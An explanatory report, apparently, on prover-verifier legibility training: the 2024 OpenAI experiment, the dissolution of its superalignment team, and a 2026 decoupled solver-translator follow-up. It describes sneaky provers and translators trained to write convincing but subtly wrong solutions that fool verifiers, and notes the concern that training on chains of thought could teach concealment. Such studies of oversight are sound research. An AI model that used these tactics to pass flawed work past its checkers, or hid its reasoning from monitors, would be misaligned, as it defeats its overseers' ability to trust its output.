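# What happened to legibility training after 2024: research, frontier developers and the dispute over its worth

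## What legibility training is and what the 2024 experiment showed

Legibility training is any training of an AI model that aims, at least in part, to make the model's output easier to check. An output is legible to the extent that a person, or another system that people trust, can follow it and spot any errors. In the best-known experiment, from July 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*) trained a strong model at OpenAI to solve school maths problems in a way that a far weaker model could check. People working under time pressure also judged these solutions more accurately than those of a strong model trained only to get the right answer. The project belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment Games team, and three of the paper's six authors had left the company by the time it appeared.

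### Language models, rewards and reasoning text

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to a prompt. Developers first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, which gives it a broad base of information. They then adapt it to particular uses in post-training, often through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

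The grader can reflect human preferences or be a mechanical test, such as checking whether the number at the end of a maths solution matches the answer key. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the second approach as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its purest form, correctness-only training, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model's working affects the score only by making a right answer more or less likely.

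That intermediate text is the chain of thought, which a model writes while working towards its answer. Recent "reasoning" models produce a lot of it and keep it separate from the answer shown to the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares how models with and without a chain of thought handle a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. The model without one answers "sugar cube" at once, then defends this line by line, explaining that a white sugar cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the coffee bean. A hurried reader might accept the sugar-cube answer, which is confident and neatly laid out.

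Training can act on the chain of thought, on the final answer, or on both. Optimisation pressure is any reward or penalty that depends, directly or indirectly, on a given piece of text. In the 2024 experiment, the worked solution was both the model's reasoning and its explanation to the reader. Much of the later argument is about whether combining the two was a good idea.

Readable solutions matter because they make models easier to supervise. A long proof or a large program is hard to grade when its author is better at the task than the grader. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for weaker supervisors, human or machine, to judge the work of stronger models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) counts prover–verifier games among these methods, along with self-critique and debate, in which models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*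 (2026) groups the OpenAI experiment with debate because both use competition to surface information that a weak judge would miss. Many of these methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Legibility training tries to widen that gap by making the solutions themselves easier to check.

### From legibility to checkability

Kirchner and colleagues compare a legible solution to a court's written opinion, which lets outsiders examine the reasons for a ruling as well as the ruling itself. They also distinguish legibility from explainability. In their sense, an explanation describes how the model reached its answer, right or wrong, and can be as complicated as the model. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer but may not show how the model reached it.

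Legibility is hard to measure directly, so the experiment used a formal stand-in, checkability. It involves a prover, which writes a solution z to a problem x, and a verifier, which gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. A prover is checkable by a given verifier when two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
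- Soundness: for every problem and every prover from the same model family, if the prover's solution is incorrect, the verifier gives it a score of 0.

A prover that gets problems wrong fails completeness however good the verifier is. Soundness covers only provers of the same family, because the team wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size and design. Nobody expects a neural network to meet either condition exactly, so the team looked for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect ones under a limited amount of attack. The automatic grader compares only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right number by accident counts as correct.

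The game that trains for these properties predates the OpenAI work. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted it from complexity theory, where an interactive proof is a dialogue between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak but trustworthy verifier. In the paper's version, the prover always argues for "yes", whatever the truth, while the verifier tries to give the correct answer. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sends a set of coordinates and the verifier inspects that spot, so it benefits from the prover's search without having to trust the prover. If the image has no plus, the prover can at best point to the patch that most resembles one, and the verifier rejects it.

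Whether such a protocol can emerge depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues analysed eight possible orderings. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to anything the prover sends, and the prover's best policy is to send nothing informative. If the verifier already knows the problem when it picks its strategy, it can adopt a rule that outputs the right answer and ignores the prover. In the ordering that works best, the verifier commits first and the problem arrives afterwards. They proved that in this case the game's equilibria, the states in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, are exactly the complete and sound protocols. In their simulations, verifiers that had trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

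Kirchner and colleagues kept the verifier-first order but changed the verifier's task from classifying an input to judging a written solution. They proved a corresponding theorem for provers that can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models cover only part of that space and produce varying outputs, and training neural networks may not reach the equilibrium, as they acknowledge. So although the theorem motivates the design, the evidence for the method has to come from the experiment.

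### How the training worked

The problems came from GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, which the team enlarged with ChatGPT. They trained the prover on one half of the training problems and the verifier on the other. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had received light extra training on maths texts, including derivations written by people. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining had used about a thousandth as much compute as the prover's.

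Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions to a problem above incorrect solutions to the same problem. In the first round, the solutions come from the initial prover. In later rounds, the team replaces some of them with solutions from the provers of all previous rounds, always with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.

The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning, using the verifier's scores. The prover is a single network, and a prompt randomly assigns it one of two roles. The helpful prover should write convincing, correct solutions, while the sneaky prover should write convincing but wrong ones. The sneaky prompt presents the task as a study aid and instructs the prover to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out.

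Both models go back to their initial weights at the start of the next round. Only the verifier's training mixture changes. It now contains the tricks that worked last time, so the prover has to find new ones. According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the process ends when the sneaky prover can no longer write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

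The team tried three reward rules for the prover and had most success with one they named signed relative convincingness. For a batch of solutions that the prover has written to one problem in one role, take each solution's verifier score V and subtract the batch average to get a centred score V′. Let s be +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and let h be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Then:

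reward = s × h × V′, if V′ is above 0

reward = −1, otherwise

Suppose the prover writes four solutions and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier score | Centred score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

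In the helpful role, the correct third solution earns less than the second, which is wrong but more convincing. This breaks a condition of the paper's theorem, which requires any solution that fits the role to earn more than any that doesn't. The researchers accepted the mismatch because they wanted to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and they found that training behaved better that way. The preference for convincingness has a limit, because a wrong solution with a centred score above 1 earns less than −1 in the helpful role. The most convincing wrong solutions therefore still earn the least.

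A comparison with one of the rejected rules shows why the odd-looking penalty is useful. The rejected rule, which is closer to the theory, gives a solution the verifier's score when it fits the role and a flat −2 when it doesn't. The researchers suspect that under this rule the two roles quickly settled into distinct styles, so a verifier could tell right from wrong by style without checking any arithmetic. To test this, they used a very small model trained to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the flat −2 rule, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to separate throughout training. Under signed relative convincingness, they were easy to separate in the early rounds, but by the last round the small model was guessing.

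### What the team measured

The baseline model was trained only for correctness and reached high accuracy. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer.

To find out how much this mattered to readers, the team asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Every contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, and none learned whether their verdicts were correct. After dropping four people whose answers looked like guesswork, the team had 15,983 judgements. They used only problems that a prover sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

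The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. When they checked solutions from a model trained only for correctness, they were slower and less accurate, and according to OpenAI's summary they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve. Human checking matters most on those problems, so the average decline understates the problem for an overseer.

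Prover–verifier training reversed the loss of legibility. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often. The training had not used the contractors' verdicts, so making solutions easier for a small model to check had also made them easier for people to check under time pressure. The researchers found this transfer surprising.

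The helpful prover achieved about half of the accuracy gain that correctness-only training delivered. This shortfall, which the experiment was the first to measure, is called the legibility tax: the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be checkable as well as correct. The idea comes from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), an essay by Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors, which defines a performance tax as any drop in capability relative to a model without the safety measure. Leike proposed expressing it as the extra computation needed at the time of use to recover the lost performance. If a developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling models in a competitive market, while automated safety research might tolerate a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original computation.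 Kirchner and colleagues measured only the loss in accuracy, so their result can't be converted directly into extra computation.

The verifier improved as well. The team trained fresh sneaky provers, which shared no weights with the helpful one, to attack the verifiers from different rounds. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps from the second round on. A verifier with a thousandth remained open to two of the three attacks until a late round. These results show that deception became harder, but three kinds of attack can't establish soundness, which must hold against every possible prover in the family.

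Meanwhile the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution sets up the correct multiplication, five times nine, but reports 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three and ends up with 75. The second error is harder to see because the arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to catch it. When the team had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion looked sounder in later rounds while the worst portion stayed bad, which is consistent with a single local flaw.

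The human evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker than the evidence on helpful ones. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, which the paper calls "potentially flawed". The contractors caught fewer sneaky errors in later rounds, but they judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline. Practice would have had the opposite effect. The paper's abstract reports the decline without the caveat.

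In the same pilot, contractors also judged solutions written for a verifier as large as the prover, and solutions produced under a third reward rule, which based the reward only on the verifier's score and assigned the prover no role. That rule made verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly from round to round.

The verifier's size mattered a great deal. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation, but with a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the prover was weak. On the Aliya problem, this prover rambled at length about "useful concepts" and ended with a total of 385 dollars. With a verifier of equal size, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust.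 The researchers suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They concede that poor settings might also explain both failures, because they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions at only one verifier size, a thousandth of the prover. If the method only works within a certain range of verifier sizes, that is a problem for its long-term purpose, because people can't be scaled to suit the prover and the gap between them and the strongest models may keep growing.

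### The limits the authors named

The experiment used only one, easy dataset of grade-school maths problems, which have short, standardised solutions. The starting model had already seen some of the GSM training problems, although a run from a model without the extra maths training followed a similar course. The experiment left harder mathematics, programming and questions of human preference for later work. The method may not suit some judgements, such as recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly explain.

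The method also needs questions with known answers, which are used to label the verifier's training data and decide the sign of the prover's reward. The researchers hoped that a model trained to be legible on these questions would stay legible where answers aren't known, but they did not test this. The method's value depends heavily on that hope, because oversight is most necessary on questions whose answers nobody knows.

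The model's reasoning also served as its explanation, so training it to be readable may have restricted how the model could think, and the team's estimate of the legibility tax may be too high. They proposed letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to rewrite the result for a reader, an idea that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* later pursued. They also favoured this separation for safety, because optimisation pressure on a chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions. The size of the tax is also uncertain because it depends on the baseline. A correctness-only run stopped earlier would have been less accurate and more legible, and the team knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

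Finally, the method is meant to help humans oversee models, but the experiment included little human testing. Accuracy under a 45-second limit is only one measure of legibility, and the contractors were checking arithmetic they could have done themselves. The paper called for more systematic studies of what helps people judge a strong model's work. Later research improves on the 2024 result to the extent that it uses harder material and problems without an answer key, keeps explanations separate from the working, and gathers better evidence from human readers.

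### Evidence on what developers do

A published experiment shows what a company's researchers tried, but not how the company trains its products. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, disclose little about that training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed as limited, and notes that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they make public, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

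Developers disclose only some of the specifics that safety researchers have asked for. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing, including any misbehaviour. None of the three companies covered all five of the indicators that the paper considers feasible to report. But each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer, so it is hard to argue that any of them is impossible to disclose.

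This report therefore grades claims about developers' practice as documented, reported or unknown. A practice is documented if the developer has stated it, for example in a paper or a model's technical report, and reported if only the press has. Otherwise it is unknown, and a company's silence about a training method is not evidence that it does or doesn't use it. Even documented claims have a weakness, since current disclosures rely largely on the developers' own evaluations, as Davies and Bearman point out. OpenAI's 2024 experiment is documented, but it is unknown from the paper alone whether the company ever used the method to train a product.

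## How OpenAI's superalignment team ended and where its work went

OpenAI founded its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024, two months before the team's legibility paper appeared. The closure is probably only part of the reason OpenAI has no well-known sequel to the paper.

### The team and its promised computing power

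Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They announced it on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, giving themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They argued that existing alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at enormous scale. Training it would require AI systems that help people evaluate other AI systems, and an understanding of how models trained on tasks people can check behave on tasks people can't. The legibility experiment was relevant to both requirements.

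The statement also promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" over the next four years. This wording gave the company considerable leeway, since it excluded capacity acquired after July 2023. The promise also covered all work on aligning superintelligence, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company could arguably have counted work done by other teams.

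Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed the team about 4% of the July 2023 total by the time the team closed. Kahn's sources did not say whether the team got that much.

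The sources' more damaging claim is that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra computing capacity, which OpenAI's researchers could make between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The promise is documented, but the evidence for the shortfall comes from these sources and from Leike's public statement that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

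Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said it had existed from the start. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever did not help direct the team after that month, which left it without the one person influential enough to argue for its share. The team published a study in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn does not report whether the shortage affected the legibility experiment.

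### Resignations and reassignments in 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" within hours, as Hetzner reported the next morning in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024). Leike explained his resignation on Friday 17 May, which Kahn mistakenly gives as the date he resigned. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

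The two leaders gave different reasons for leaving. Sutskever said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally, and that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial general AI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had joined Anthropic, a rival developer, by 30 May.

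Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models already in development, and less on theoretical approaches to making future ones safe. Legibility training did not fit neatly into either category, because it was experimental work on existing models but was mainly meant to help people check future models that would outperform them.

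In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that OpenAI had more likely stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously than found the team obsolete. If the team had merely become obsolete, he reasons, Sutskever and Leike could both have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. The argument is stronger for Leike, who left in protest, than for Sutskever, who endorsed the company as he left. Sutskever's endorsement deserves somewhat less weight, however, because Kahn reports that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing it.

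More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, estimated that about 30 staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 remained. Goldman (2024) published the estimate in late August in *Exodus at OpenAI*. It is one former employee's count of a loosely defined group, which is not the same as the group of 25 that OpenAI reassigned in May. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. As Goldman reports it, the reply neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers.

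Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it, but he said he could not speak for all of them. At least one, John Schulman, gave a different reason when he left for Anthropic in August. Schulman, a cofounder thanked in the legibility paper for feedback on drafts, wrote that he was not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research" and that company leaders had been very committed to investing in it, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported.

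### Where the six authors went

Three of the six authors, Harri Edwards, Jan Leike and Yuri Burda, had already left when the paper appeared. Goldman's list of departures in late August also includes Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the two lead authors, so at least four of the six had left by the end of that summer. Jeffrey Wu, whom the paper thanks for technical advice, is on the list too.

Leike describes his team at Anthropic as studying how to align an automated alignment researcher, including through scalable oversight, which is very close to the plan he had helped write for OpenAI. *Jan Kirchner*, a short biography from the Foresight Institute, places Kirchner at Anthropic too. It credits him with work on auditing language models for hidden objectives, which means looking for goals that a model has acquired but doesn't reveal. Auditing examines the model and does not require it to write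 more clearly. Neither description mentions later work on legibility training, though short professional profiles leave out a lot.

The other lead author, Yining Chen, may have stayed at OpenAI. The Org's directory entry, *Yining Chen*, lists her on the technical staff since July 2023, but third-party directories are often out of date. The paper doesn't mark Nat McAleese as having left, which suggests he was still at the company when it appeared. Neither the paper nor Goldman gives a destination for Edwards or Burda.

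Some of the ideas may have continued under another name. McAleese and Leike also co-wrote *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI paper on critic models, which help people find errors in code but leave the code itself unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that their sneaky prover could supply flawed examples for training such critics. A developer could do this without calling it legibility training.

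### OpenAI's later alignment groups

OpenAI kept people working on alignment after May 2024. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* that the company still had a "head of alignment", Mia Glaese, in July 2026. A staff memo Zeff saw also put the safety teams under her.

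Altman announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam on 25 September 2024. Its name was the most similar to the superalignment team's, but it was not a successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the seven-person team in early 2026, moved its employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

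Press accounts of the mission alignment team's purpose differ. Ropek's TechCrunch article, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), quotes a company description about keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The website Ftrain quotes the same article differently, as saying that the team existed to communicate the mission to employees and the public. If Ftrain's version is closer to the truth, as Platformer's account suggests, OpenAI lost little or no capacity for research on training methods by closing the team. Achiam had left by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

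OpenAI repeatedly reorganised the groups whose work was closer to the superalignment team's. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems from 2024 until he left in July 2026, oversaw model alignment and rewards based on written rules. Stan counts the 2026 merger of safety into research as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

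Later that summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, and OpenAI denied it. According to an update to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides described much the same arrangement, with senior staff responsible for separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk. They disagreed about whether that was still a team. A team's closure can therefore reveal little about its work. The reassignments of 2024 raise a similar difficulty, since the 25 people could in principle have taken their projects with them.

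### Whether losing the team stopped the work

One reason to blame the break-up is that the paper had called for a lot of follow-up work, and most of the researchers best placed to do it left within months. The leadership was also putting more weight on testing current models. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a long account of the company's alignment research. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) does not mention prover–verifier games.

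But a lack of publications is weak evidence that research has ended. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AI risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, the company might have continued the work without announcing it. OpenAI did publish the legibility paper after closing the team, so any restriction did not cover that result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's approach in terms of model alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards and monitoring. "Model alignment" could include training for legible answers, but the term is too broad to show whether it does.

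A rival explanation is that the models had changed in a way that would have given OpenAI a reason to abandon the original design even if nobody had resigned. Pachocki dates the first convincing results on reasoning models to mid-2023, around the time OpenAI founded the superalignment team. He writes that the company understood the value of monitoring the models' chains of thought while it was developing them, and hid that text from users of the first such product, o1-preview, to avoid pressure to make it look good. Rewarding a model for readable reasoning, as the 2024 experiment did, would have broken that policy.

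This explains only part of the gap. The policy still allowed training on the final answer, so a team that wanted to continue could have tried the paper's proposal to have a separate model write the explanation. Pachocki also gave his account after the fact, and he had helped lead the reasoning project whose importance he describes.

The method requires known answers, which could also have discouraged a company, because a developer with an answer key can train directly for correctness and avoid the legibility tax. But Kirchner and colleagues saw this requirement as a problem to work on and suggested using other signals, such as whether a model's answers agree with one another. Outside researchers also found the idea promising enough to develop further, so the limitation cannot have made the whole approach look hopeless.

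The authors may also have simply preferred other projects. Auditing and automated alignment research address the same broad worry as legibility training, and a researcher could reasonably think them more urgent. This explanation is hard to separate from the loss of the team, because Leike left partly over the conditions his team worked under, but his move to Anthropic helps tell them apart. He and Kirchner were again at the same company, and Leike's team there had scalable oversight in its remit. If the lack of a supportive team had been the main obstacle, one might expect them to return to legibility training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists research on "easy-to-hard" techniques, which concern whether training on questions people can answer carries over to harder ones, a problem the 2024 paper left open. This work is related to the prover–verifier experiment but doesn't continue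 it.

The team's break-up is a good explanation for why no follow-up came quickly, but a weaker one for why no prominent follow-up appeared in more than two years, because OpenAI kept an alignment group and could have hired others to continue the work. The shift to reasoning models probably mattered more over those years, since it gave the company a different way to oversee its models and a reason not to train the text that the 2024 experiment had trained.

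Internal dates would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If the legibility project had wound down before May 2024, the resignations did not end it. If researchers had planned a second experiment and lost their computing power or colleagues when the team closed, the break-up ended the project. Records of a later attempt that failed on harder problems would suggest a problem with the method itself, while a decision to cancel the project because of the rule against training reasoning would support the explanation based on hidden chains of thought. If OpenAI continued the superalignment team's other research, on critics or on weak models supervising strong ones, after the same reorganisation, something more specific must have happened to legibility training. Any of the six authors could probably settle much of this by saying whether anyone proposed a sequel and why it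 did or didn't go ahead.

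## New versions of the prover–verifier game in academic research

Most of the open research on prover–verifier games since 2024 has come from universities, with no well-known sequel from OpenAI. The closest follow-up, from February 2026, tries to remove the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for a checker. Accuracy barely drops, but the researchers did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. No academic group appears to have run such a test on a model trained this way.

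### A solver and a translator

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of the South Korean university KAIST, turns the 2024 paper's idea of a separate rewriting model into a game. Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's text, and writes a proof that a weaker verifier can check. The translator has to end on the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it meets this requirement, whereas research on chains of thought usually uses the word for text that reflects how the model really reached its answer.

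Splitting the work requires a new definition of completeness. Kim and Lee consider it unnatural that the 2024 definition failed any prover that got problems wrong, because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs for others. They treat correctness as a separate property and define checkability as follows:

- Completeness: for every problem, if the prover's solution is correct, the verifier gives it a score of 1.
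- Soundness: for every problem and every possible solution, if the solution is incorrect, the verifier gives it a score of 0.

A prover that never gets anything right now counts as complete, because it has no correct solutions for the verifier to reject. The system's usefulness therefore depends on a good solver and a translator that preserves the solver's answers. Soundness is now stricter because it covers every possible text, not only those a prover of the same family would write.

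As in the original game, one network plays two roles. The faithful translator argues for the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the true answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. It can then reuse the solver's reasoning, if that reasoning is wrong but convincing, or invent a flaw of its own.

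Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and both conditions above hold. The verifier can always reach zero error by classifying perfectly, so its error must be zero at equilibrium, which rules out rejecting a correct translation. If the verifier would accept any incorrect proof, the sneaky translator could switch to it and earn more. A faithful translator that had changed an answer could gain by restoring the original, because the theorem assumes that an output that fits the translator's role always earns more than one that doesn't.

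This argument relies on a perfect classifier being available to the verifier. Since a solution counts as correct whenever its final answer matches the key, a perfect classifier could read the last line and ignore the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee readable proofs. Any pressure towards readability has to come from the verifier being too weak to solve the problems alone, which the theorem doesn't model. The 2024 theorem, which is proved similarly, appears to have the same gap.

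### How the reward treats wrong answers

In training, the translator writes four versions of each solution. Kim and Lee take the verifier's scores for the four, subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If v′ is the normalised score, the faithful translator's reward is:

reward = −2, if the translation changes the solver's answer

reward = −2, if it keeps the answer and v′ is 0 or below

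reward = v′, if it keeps the answer, v′ is above 0 and the solver was right

reward = −v′, if it keeps the answer, v′ is above 0 and the solver was wrong

Suppose all four versions keep the solver's answer and the verifier's scores are evenly spaced.

| Normalised verifier score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
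| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

The training algorithm compares each version's reward with the average of the other three. It reinforces the most convincing version most strongly when the solver was right, but when the solver was wrong, the version only slightly more convincing than average earns the highest reward. The most convincing version earns −1.34 in that case, which is still above the other three's average of −1.48, so training makes even that version a little more likely.

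The translator thus learns to present a wrong answer fairly convincingly, though not as convincingly as it can. It has no incentive to make the mistake easy to see, because a translation that exposed the error would presumably get a low score from the verifier, and so a reward of −2. Correcting the error also gets −2, because it changes the answer. The 2024 rule gave the lowest rewards to very convincing wrong solutions. Kim and Lee's rule can't, because with four versions a normalised score never exceeds about 1.73, so even the most convincing wrong translation gets more than −2.

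The translator isn't told whether the solver was right, so it can treat wrong answers differently only if it can recognise them. The reward in the theorem is worse in this respect, because it rewards the faithful translator more for a more convincing proof even when the solver was wrong. Kim and Lee note that in those cases both translators are trying to trick the verifier.

### What the experiment showed about the tax

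Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, which has seven billion parameters, as both solver and translator. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 16,000 grade-school maths problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translators, and tested on another 1,024.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver after correctness-only training | 57.0% |
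| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was bound to nearly match the solver's. It would have been just as accurate if its proofs had been unintelligible but ended with the same answers. The lack of a legibility tax is therefore good news only if the proofs became easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong proofs, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful translator's proofs became shorter and more structured. They acknowledge that they ran no human experiments, and they don't report whether people or models can judge the correctness of the translations more accurately than that of the solver's own text.

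One of Kim and Lee's examples gives some reason for doubt, though it is only a single sample. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. The trained solver calculates 126 for the second day, adds 42 and gets 168. Before training, the translator's proof was wordy but included the addition. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator's proof gives 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's proof has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which proof is right, a reader has to remember that the answer should be a total and do the addition without help. Kim and Lee present this as an improvement, but by the usual meaning of legibility it is at best a mixed one.

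The comparison with the ordinary game has problems too. The ordinary prover achieved only about 27% of the solver's gain over the base model, compared with about half in OpenAI's experiment. But it had to start writing its proof immediately, while the translator could use all of the solver's working. Kim and Lee say that this lack of prior reasoning "could have been another main cause" of the tax. Their prover also started from a model that could solve fewer than one problem in ten, whereas OpenAI's was already fairly good at such problems. Kim and Lee stopped the ordinary game at round four because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. A fairer baseline would let a single prover reason privately before writing its proof, and would apply the training only to the proof. If that prover did as well as the solver, the tax would come from the lack of prior reasoning,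 and a second model would be unnecessary.

The result still supports the 2024 authors' suspicion that the tax came partly from using one text as both working and explanation. Separating the two doesn't remove the tax, however. By Leike's measure, which is based on extra computation at the time of use, a translation as long as the original solution could mean a tax close to 100%, though shorter proofs would lower it. The system could also lose some accuracy if the verifier rejects translations of correct answers, and Kim and Lee don't report how often that happens.

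### Whether a translated proof reflects the solver's reasoning

A translated proof is weak evidence of how the solver reached its answer. The translator is prompted to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on whether the final answer matches. It can therefore replace a muddled argument with a cleaner one, or write an argument for an answer the solver guessed.

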